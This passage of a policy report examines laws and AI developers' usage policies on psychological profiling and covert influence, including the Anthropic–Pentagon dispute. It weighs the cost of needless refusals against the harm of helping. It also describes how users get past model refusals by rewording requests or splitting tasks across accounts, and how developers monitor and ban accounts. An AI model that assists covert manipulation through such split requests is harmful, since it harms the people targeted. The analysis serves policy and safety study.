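Enforcement also depends on what platforms disclose. Facebook and Instagram disclosed only age, gender and location targeting, so their ads would have been much harder to check than those on X, which published more. But X's public records omitted that some advertisers had targeted people resembling the followers of particular politicians. This targeting was found in data that volunteers downloaded from their own accounts.

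### The United States

American federal law has traditionally regulated privacy by sector, with no general rule against inferring someone's psychology. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2019 it found that Cambridge Analytica had deceived Facebook users, because the app that collected their data falsely told them it would not take their names or other identifying information. The FTC did not treat the company's estimates of users' personalities as the violation.

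The U.S. Constitution may protect some profiling. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescription records for marketing. Drug companies had used the records to tailor sales pitches to individual doctors. The court treated the law as a restriction on speech, so broad bans on tailored persuasion are hard to defend.

The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts the records US federal agencies can keep on how people exercise rights such as free speech, with exceptions that include authorised law enforcement. It protects only citizens and permanent residents, so it wouldn't cover the student visa holders whose posts the State Department reportedly planned to review.

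State laws fill some gaps:

- Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting scans of face geometry or voiceprints. Its biometric law doesn't cover inferences from text and exempts government agencies.
- California counts inferences about a person's "psychological trends" and attitudes as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile. Residents can ask to see them, but the law has no general ban on making them and applies mainly to larger businesses.

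Other rules limit how the US military and intelligence agencies may influence Americans. Congress forbids the Defense Department to spend money on propaganda within the United States unless a law specifically authorises it. The government may not conduct covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion, policies or media. Neither rule restricts psychological inference about Americans or protects people abroad.

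### Freedom of thought and the law of war

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, protects freedom of thought and the right to hold opinions without interference. The treaty sometimes lets governments limit what people say, but it allows no exceptions to the right to hold an opinion. The UN committee that interprets the treaty says states may not take away people's rights because of their "actual, perceived or supposed opinions". This would cover punishing someone because an algorithm had wrongly labelled them disloyal.

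It is less clear when influence becomes interference. The committee says states may not coerce people into holding an opinion, but advertisers, preachers and politicians try to change minds without coercion. In 2021 Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's expert on freedom of religion, proposed that freedom of thought should include a right not to reveal one's thoughts and a right not to have them impermissibly altered. If courts adopted the first of these, covert inference might violate freedom of thought before anyone sent a message. Governments also disagree about how far their duties extend to people in other countries, and China has signed the treaty but not ratified it.

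The law of armed conflict is more permissive. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which most states have joined, allows ruses such as decoys and misinformation. Faking radio traffic to exploit a general's fear of encirclement is therefore legal. Killing or capturing him after pretending to surrender would be perfidy, which the protocol forbids because it abuses the trust that protects people who really surrender.

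Propaganda aimed at civilians is generally lawful too, and no rule specifically forbids tailoring it to their fears. But the protocol bans threats of violence whose main purpose is to terrorise civilians. An army may tell a town that the war is lost, but may not threaten to bomb its school mainly to cause panic. An occupying power may not use propaganda to recruit local people into its forces. States are also responsible for encouraging violations. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had encouraged breaches of humanitarian law by giving Nicaraguan rebels a manual on psychological operations.

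### A contractor and a civilian

Suppose a contractor abroad works for a foreign military intelligence service. It uses a language model to analyze the public posts of a woman in Berlin, and the model infers that she fears her son will be sent to war. The contractor then uses a fake account to befriend her and urge her to spread false stories about the German army.

| Rules | Inferring her fear | Keeping it on file | Messaging her covertly |
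|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | No ban, because the evidence is text | No ban | Banned only if significant harm is likely, and the military exclusion may apply |
| GDPR | Applies in principle | Applies, most strictly to political or health data | Restricts the use of her data |
| Political advertising regulation | Doesn't apply by itself | Doesn't apply by itself | Applies only if the messages are political advertising |
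| US law, if she lived in Chicago | No general ban | Few limits on a foreign contractor | May violate laws on fraud or conspiracy |
| Freedom of thought | Unsettled | Unsettled | Forbids coercion, but its reach across borders is disputed |
| Law of armed conflict, during a war | No specific ban | No specific ban | Allows propaganda but not threats meant to terrorise |

The AI Act can apply to companies outside Europe when their systems' output is used in Europe. But its military exclusion isn't expressly limited to European forces, so the contractor might claim it. A court could reject that argument because the Act's explanatory text bases the exclusion on the defence policies of the EU and its members.

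The GDPR covers the most steps. It can apply to foreign organisations that monitor the behaviour of people in Europe, and the contractor didn't have unlimited rights over the posts just because they were public. But the law would be hard to enforce. Several European regulators have fined Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, and have had difficulty collecting the money. A contractor that worked secretly for a foreign government would be even harder to identify and punish.

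Criminal charges have the same weakness. In 2018 American prosecutors charged 13 Russians and three Russian companies over a covert social media campaign. The individuals stayed out of reach, and in 2020 prosecutors dropped the case against the one company that had contested it in court.

Regulators can more easily act against the social network that carries the messages. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from intentional manipulation of their services. The platform could remove the fake account as a result, but the contractor would still have its file on the woman.

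## What AI models should and should not help with

European law would be hard to enforce against the foreign contractor that befriended the woman in Berlin. But if the contractor relied on a commercial language model, the model's developer could forbid the work, train the model to refuse it, or close the contractor's account.

Developers publish usage policies, which tell customers what they may do with a product, and documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which describe how the models should respond. The two can differ, because a model may answer a request that the usage policy prohibits.

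### The written rules

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, contain the broadest ban on profiling. They forbid "evaluation or classification of individuals" by social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data, which includes inferring sensitive attributes. Read literally, the ban would stop someone like Willison from profiling strangers on a forum, and also a father from asking whether his son's messages sound depressed. OpenAI presumably doesn't mean to ban the father's question, but the rule has no exception for it.

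Anthropic's *Usage Policy* depends more on purpose. It bans compiling dossiers to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm someone, and rating people's trustworthiness "without notification or their consent". It permits aggregated analysis and analysis that people have agreed to. Its rule on emotion recognition is broader than OpenAI's or the EU's because it also applies outside work and school and covers any type of evidence, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Its ban on inferring political opinions applies only to inferences from biometric data. However, Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* tells customers not to have agents build profiles from people's sensitive characteristics.

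Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, revised in December 2024, bans tracking people without their consent but has no specific rule on personality or emotion. Meta publishes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Its 2025 policy for Llama 4 bans inferring private or sensitive information about people without a legal right to do so. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which places no limits on use.

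| Practice | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google, 2024 | Meta's Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profiling individuals | Banned in broad terms | Banned for harmful purposes or without consent, depending on the type | Tracking without consent banned | Depends on legal rights to the data |
| Inferring emotion | Banned at work and in education | Banned generally | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Influence operations | Manipulation, deception and all political campaigning banned | Fake personas, hidden sponsorship and deceptive campaigns banned | Impersonation and deceptive political claims banned | Disinformation and fake engagement banned |

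An honest campaign that sorted voters by their inferred fears would break OpenAI's rules more clearly than Anthropic's. In 2025 Anthropic announced restrictions on "voter and campaign targeting", but the democratic processes section of its current policy bans deception and intimidation and doesn't mention targeting.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) told models not to help manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups. One example was a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. In another, a user describes himself and asks the model to persuade him to change his vote. The model was supposed to give him general arguments, because otherwise anyone could obtain tailored persuasion by posing as the target. But the document also allowed models to classify text supplied by a user, even if the result would normally be prohibited. That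 exception might have covered a profiler who pasted in a stranger's posts.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision organised around five values, including minimising harm and supporting people's ability to make their own choices. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the revision leaves unchanged the red-line principles, which in the earlier edition ruled out mass surveillance and targeted manipulation. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult requests.

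Much of the new guidance concerns what a model knows about its own user. According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), the model should distinguish what users said from what it inferred, and an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction. If a woman has told the model that she is pregnant, a message it drafts to her colleagues must not reveal this. These rules protect the user much more than they protect a stranger whose posts the user asks about.

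### Exceptions for governments

OpenAI requires customers to get its approval before using its models for national security, intelligence or law enforcement. It can also exempt particular partners from other rules, but not to allow "mass domestic surveillance". That limit does not cover people abroad, who are the usual targets of military influence operations. Anthropic may agree on different restrictions with a government customer if it considers the safeguards adequate.

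Meta bans military use of Llama, but in November 2024 it made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. In February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to pursue AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over such limits. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* reports that Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude, except for mass surveillance of Americans or killing without human involvement. The Pentagon demanded to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. A $200 million contract collapsed, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

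In August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon's labeling of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude, but it could not order other agencies and contractors to shun the company (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). A month later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). That court doesn't hear appeals from California, so its decision did not overturn the earlier ruling.

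Neither of Anthropic's two limits was about influence operations, and a PsyOps unit could have profiled a foreign general without violating them. But the dispute shows how much a developer can lose by refusing a powerful customer.

### Whether models follow the rules

OpenAI acknowledges in the Model Spec that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. In early 2025, it began testing how well its models follow each of the Spec's principles. The most informative evidence on how models handle psychological profiling, though, comes from research that had other aims.

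In most of the studies described earlier, researchers directly asked a model to estimate someone's personality, income or politics, and the model usually did so. Argyle and colleagues used GPT-4 to write political messages tailored to individual participants. In their 2023 study of Reddit comments, Staab and colleagues concluded that the safety training of the time did little to stop models from inferring personal attributes. Google's models refused most often, in about a tenth of cases, and seemed to do so because the comments mentioned sensitive subjects such as domestic violence.

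These studies may make models look more compliant than they are. Researchers can reword a refused request or switch models, and the paper may include only the version that worked. Many of the people studied had also agreed to take part, and newer models may refuse more often.

ChatGPT refused to help discredit Japan's prime minister. Bloomberg Government describes the request as one to plan an online campaign, so its purpose was clear. A request to describe what someone is like may have the same purpose without revealing it.

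A better test would send models pairs of requests that differ in one detail, such as whether a patient has agreed to the analysis. It would count needless refusals as well as harmful help.

Testing the new rules on memory requires real accounts. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP Blog, 2026) describes an audit of ChatGPT with 160 American users before the midterm elections. Each user asked the same political questions twice with memory on and twice with it off, and two AI judges rated the answers for partisan slant. Comparing each person's answers with memory on and off can isolate the effect of memory. A similar audit could check whether the model correctly explains how it used its memories of a user.

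### The case for refusal

The argument that models should refuse to help with covert psychological influence has four premises:

1. It wrongs people to influence them covertly through weaknesses that someone has inferred.
2. A model's help makes this materially cheaper.
3. Refusing reduces the harm.
4. Legitimate users lose less from refusals than the targets gain.

The claim that it wrongs people to influence them through weaknesses they haven't mentioned is convincing only for influence they would reject if they understood it. It needs this limit because anyone who deals with people responds to such weaknesses. A nurse who notices that a patient fears needles may distract him without saying why, but she is helping him get an injection he wants. A swindler who notices a widow's loneliness uses it against her. The narrower claim holds even when the inference is mistaken or the message fails,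 just as attempted fraud is wrong even when nobody loses money. Many people make an exception for war, where they accept that an army may exploit an enemy general's fears to deceive him.

There is good evidence that models make the work cheaper. In the study by Lermen and colleagues, each attempt to identify a pseudonymous user cost at most $4, so 10,000 attempts would cost at most $40,000. Paying an investigator $30 an hour to spend two hours on each of 10,000 people would cost $600,000.

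Lower costs matter most when a single success is worth a lot. A political campaign may gain little from cheaper tailoring, which has added little to persuasion in large experiments, but a romance scammer can profit even if only one target in thousands falls for the scam. OpenAI reports that one such operation often approached American men in their 40s who worked in medicine by replying to their posts about golf. The scammers needed to know a target's job, age and hobby, but they did not need a personality score.

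The claim that refusal reduces harm faces the objection that a refused user can turn to an open-weight model. Let s be the share of refused users who find a substitute, and q the substitute's effectiveness compared with the original model. Then:

share of harm prevented = 1 − s × q

If 80% of the users a model refuses switch to a substitute that is 90% as effective, refusal prevents 28% of the harm. For inferring psychological states, substitutes may already be almost equally effective. Hallmen and colleagues found that open models matched experts' ratings of facial emotion, and the operators behind the Chinese "cyber special operations" profiled their targets with models they ran themselves. Careless users and small-time scammers are less likely to switch than a state agency is, so refusal probably prevents more of the harm they would do.

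Refusal can also keep a developer from seeing what a user is doing, and OpenAI learned about those Chinese operations from a user's requests. Still, a developer may reasonably refuse to take part in something wrong even when the harm will happen anyway.

The last premise depends on how many innocent people make the same request. Asking how to give bad news to an anxious boss is a request to tailor a message to an inferred weakness, and nearly everyone who asks means well. Suppose p is the share of requests that come from people with harmful aims, H the extra harm that helping one of them would do, and L what a legitimate user loses from a refusal. By this reckoning, refusing is worthwhile when:

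p × H × (1 − s × q) > (1 − p) × L

If one request in 10,000 is malicious and refusal prevents 28% of the harm, refusing is justified only when the harm from a malicious request is at least about 36,000 times the loss from refusing a legitimate one. If half of the requests are malicious, the harm need be only about 3.6 times the loss. Nobody has measured these quantities for psychological profiling, but the comparison shows why a rule that makes sense for requests for lists of vulnerable strangers would be unreasonable for requests for advice about a boss.

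Refusing lawful defence work can do serious harm. Without a truthful, well-written appeal to surrender, soldiers who would have given up may fight on and die. If only developers in democracies refuse, their countries' adversaries keep the advantage. These are good reasons to make exceptions for particular tasks under written conditions. They don't justify permitting every lawful use, because the law allows a great deal of psychological inference, and a system that profiles foreign officers would work just as well on opposition politicians at home.

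Exceptions for governments also raise a fairness problem. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for AI that many people can use, rather than AI that only a few control or benefit from. If only approved agencies may use AI to profile people, the capability stays with those who have the most power over others.

### Too inaccurate to trust, too powerful to allow

Critics of psychological inference often call it both too inaccurate to rely on and too powerful to permit. These complaints seem to conflict. If the inference is nearly guesswork, a manipulator should gain nothing from it, and an employer might as well use it too if it works well enough to manipulate people.

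In an invented example, a program searches the posts of 100,000 people for signs of acute distress, and 5,000 of them are in distress. It flags 30% of the distressed people and 10% of the rest, so it flags 1,500 people correctly and 9,500 wrongly. Only 14% of those flagged are in distress, so an employer who assumed they all were would be wrong about 86% of them.

A swindler could profit from the same list. He would have to contact about 30,000 users at random to reach 1,500 distressed people, but only 11,000 using the list. The list helps him most if each approach takes days of conversation or risks a report to the platform. He may lose some time through his mistakes, but he won't lose a job or a reputation, as the employee might.

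The inaccuracy of these estimates is a reason not to judge individuals by them. Even weak estimates can help manipulators search large populations, which is a reason not to let manipulators use them. Better accuracy would make individuals less likely to be misjudged, but it would also make the estimates more useful to manipulators. Both concerns hold even if models can't steer people at will, and the persuasion experiments don't support the claim that they can. Inaccuracy does hinder a manipulator who has to influence one particular person, because he can't move on to someone else after a wrong guess.

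### Hard cases

A patient gives her therapist a daily diary and asks for a model to track her mood from it. The data are intimate and she is fully identifiable, but there is little to object to because she agreed to the analysis, knows about it, and can say when it is wrong. Her consent covers only this purpose, so the therapist could not pass the results to her insurer. OpenAI's ban on classifying individuals would forbid the analysis if read literally. Anthropic's policy allows it, but requires a qualified person to review any assessment of a mental health condition before anyone relies on it.

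Diplomats and journalists have good reason to study how a foreign leader negotiates, even though she will never consent to it, because she negotiates on behalf of the public. A model might conclude from past talks that she concedes late and wants a public gesture in return. That conclusion concerns how she does her job, and others can check it against the record. A theory that she fears abandonment because her father died young can't be checked in the same way, and would mainly help someone who wanted to hurt her. A model can reasonably analyze her conduct and decline to speculate about her childhood.

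Voter segments contain no names, and parties have always spoken to groups about their concerns. A party that learns from a survey that tenants worry about eviction can send them its housing policy. It could also infer which tenants are neurotic and send them frightening stories. A useful test is whether the party could tell recipients why they got the message without making it less effective. Few people would mind hearing that they were chosen because they rent their home, but most would mind hearing that software had rated them as anxious.

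A signed, truthful surrender appeal can save lives on both sides, even though enemy soldiers have not agreed to receive it and the sender wants their side to lose. An army can address a whole brigade without profiling anyone in it. The promises have to be true, because a soldier who trusts a false offer of safety may be killed. A message that named one soldier's daughter and her school would be a threat, however politely it was worded. A model usually can't verify whether an appeal comes from an army, a militia or a hoaxer, so the developer has to establish who the sender is through its approval process.

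Nobody should expect a model to find disloyal staff. When disloyalty is rare, nearly everyone it flags will be loyal, and those people may lose their careers. Announcing the search in a staff handbook might satisfy Anthropic's condition about notification, but people who would lose their jobs by objecting haven't freely consented. A security team looking for whoever copied certain files can instead examine the access logs, which record what people did.

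A request for a list of anxious people to message raises nearly all the concerns in the other cases, because the people are identifiable, probably don't know they are on the list, and may be easy to exploit. But a dental clinic might need the same kind of list to contact patients who have asked for extra help before appointments. A manipulator's list could look the same as the clinic's, so the model should ask where the data came from and what the messages are for. A manipulator can lie, but the developer would then have clear grounds for closing the account.

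| Case | Identifiable | Consent | Hidden from the people concerned | Harm if the inference is wrong | Reasonable help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's diary | Yes | Yes | No | Moderate, and the patient can correct it | Yes, with a clinician |
| Leader's negotiating style | Yes | No | Often | A failed negotiation, or worse in a crisis | Yes, for public conduct |
| Voter segments | Usually not | Rarely | Depends on the campaign | Small for each voter | Yes, if the campaign could explain its choice |
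| Surrender appeals | No | No | No, if signed | Possibly fatal if the promise is false | Yes, for approved forces |
| Disloyal staff | Yes | Not freely given | Often | A ruined career | No |
| Anxious people to message | Yes | Usually not | Usually | Unwanted or exploitative messages | No, unless they asked for the service |

Scale can change whether a model should help, even if everything else stays the same. A man who asks how to apologise to his anxious sister knows her, and she can tell him if he has misjudged her. A sender who tailors messages to the inferred psychological states of 50,000 strangers can't correct most of the mistakes and may never hear about them.

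### Safeguards other than refusal

A model can say that it is guessing and offer other explanations, for example that a person who seems angry may be concentrating. This helps a careful reader if the model expresses more doubt when it is more likely to be wrong, but how well models do this has varied from task to task. Software that copies a score into a database may also discard the caveat, and a scammer doesn't need certainty.

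**Allowing only group analysis.** Anthropic's exception for aggregated analysis fits the evidence well, since models assess groups better than individuals. But a user can sometimes work out an individual's score from two group averages. Suppose a model rates the average anxiety of 20 employees at 3.10, and the average without Maya at 3.05. Her score must be 20 × 3.10 − 19 × 3.05, or 4.05. Minimum group sizes don't prevent this, but adding random noise to each average can. Group analysis can also be directly useful for manipulation, as in GoLaxy's advice on how to address Taiwan's political camps.

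**Monitoring accounts.** Developers catch some of this activity. OpenAI (2025) reported in October that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) reports bans on accounts that used its models for surveillance planning and for "targeted profiling" of critics and others. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, a total that covers violations of any of its policies or terms.

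The number of bans doesn't show how much profiling the companies missed or what the bans prevented. OpenAI found that a covert Chinese campaign against American data centres had not spread meaningfully beyond its own activity, but the campaign might have failed even without bans. Banned users can open new accounts or run a model on their own computers. Monitoring also requires a company to examine private conversations and infer users' intentions, and these inferences can lead to false accusations, as other psychological inferences can.

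Verifying customers' identities makes it harder to run thousands of anonymous accounts. OpenAI also requires approval for services that resell access to its models, since customers could otherwise use them to easily avoid the checks. But a respectable front, such as the Russian operators' research centre in Latin America, can still pass the checks. Verification helps least when a customer is open about its identity but is itself the danger, such as a security ministry that wants to profile its critics.

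**Human review.** Anthropic requires that a qualified person review recommendations about matters such as hiring and dismissal, and have the authority to change them. OpenAI forbids customers from automating high-stakes actions without human review. Review can work well for job titles and other facts that a reviewer can check, but it is much less promising for loyalty or what a person feels, because the reviewer has no better evidence than the model. There seems to be no good evidence that reviewers catch a model's mistakes about people's psychology. They would have a better chance of catching them if the model listed the posts it used for each inference and the person concerned could reply.

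**Disclosure.** Wei and colleagues' chatbot seemed to lose most of its advantage once participants knew about the sensing. Anthropic requires public-facing chatbots to say that they are AI, but this doesn't tell people that the chatbot has profiled them. According to Cornelißen, OpenAI's new Spec requires models to answer accurately when users ask how they used personal context. But most people won't think to ask, and a covert operator won't tell them unprompted.

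Users can get around refusal, and several of the other measures, by splitting the work into requests that each look harmless. A user might ask for a summary of a woman's posts, then use a different account to ask for a kind letter to a mother whose son may be sent to war. A developer could connect the two requests only by keeping and comparing users' conversations, which would make monitoring intrude even further on users' privacy.

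### Removing the clues from text

People can also protect themselves by changing what they publish. Ordinary anonymisation software removes names, addresses and other identifiers, but leaves many of the clues that language models use. Lermen and colleagues' agent used these clues to identify most of the Hacker News users in their study. Staab and colleagues found that a commercial anonymisation tool gave limited protection against inference.

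A better tool looks for clues instead of names. The sentence "After my night shift on the ward I helped my daughter revise for her Abitur" suggests that the writer is a middle-aged nurse or doctor in Germany. "After work I helped my child revise" reveals much less and keeps most of the meaning. Staab and colleagues later automated this by having a model guess the writer's attributes and then rewrite the text to remove the clues, repeating as needed. Their method protected privacy better than the commercial tool and kept more of the text useful.

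Khan and colleagues found that a few posts often hold much of the evidence, so editing those posts may remove many of the clues. But their study didn't test this, and the remaining posts might contain other clues to the same facts.

Psychological clues are harder to remove than biographical ones because they are often the point of the message. A mother who writes that she can't sleep because she fears her son will be called up could leave out her town and her job, but she couldn't leave out the fear without losing what she wanted to say. Rewriting her message also wouldn't change copies that others have already saved, or hide her photographs and contacts.

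A model that warns someone what her posts reveal about her psychological state has to make the same inferences as a person who wants to exploit it. A model that refused all psychological profiling could not warn her. An open-weight model on her own computer could do so without sending her posts to anyone, but the same model could also help a contractor who is looking for people like her.
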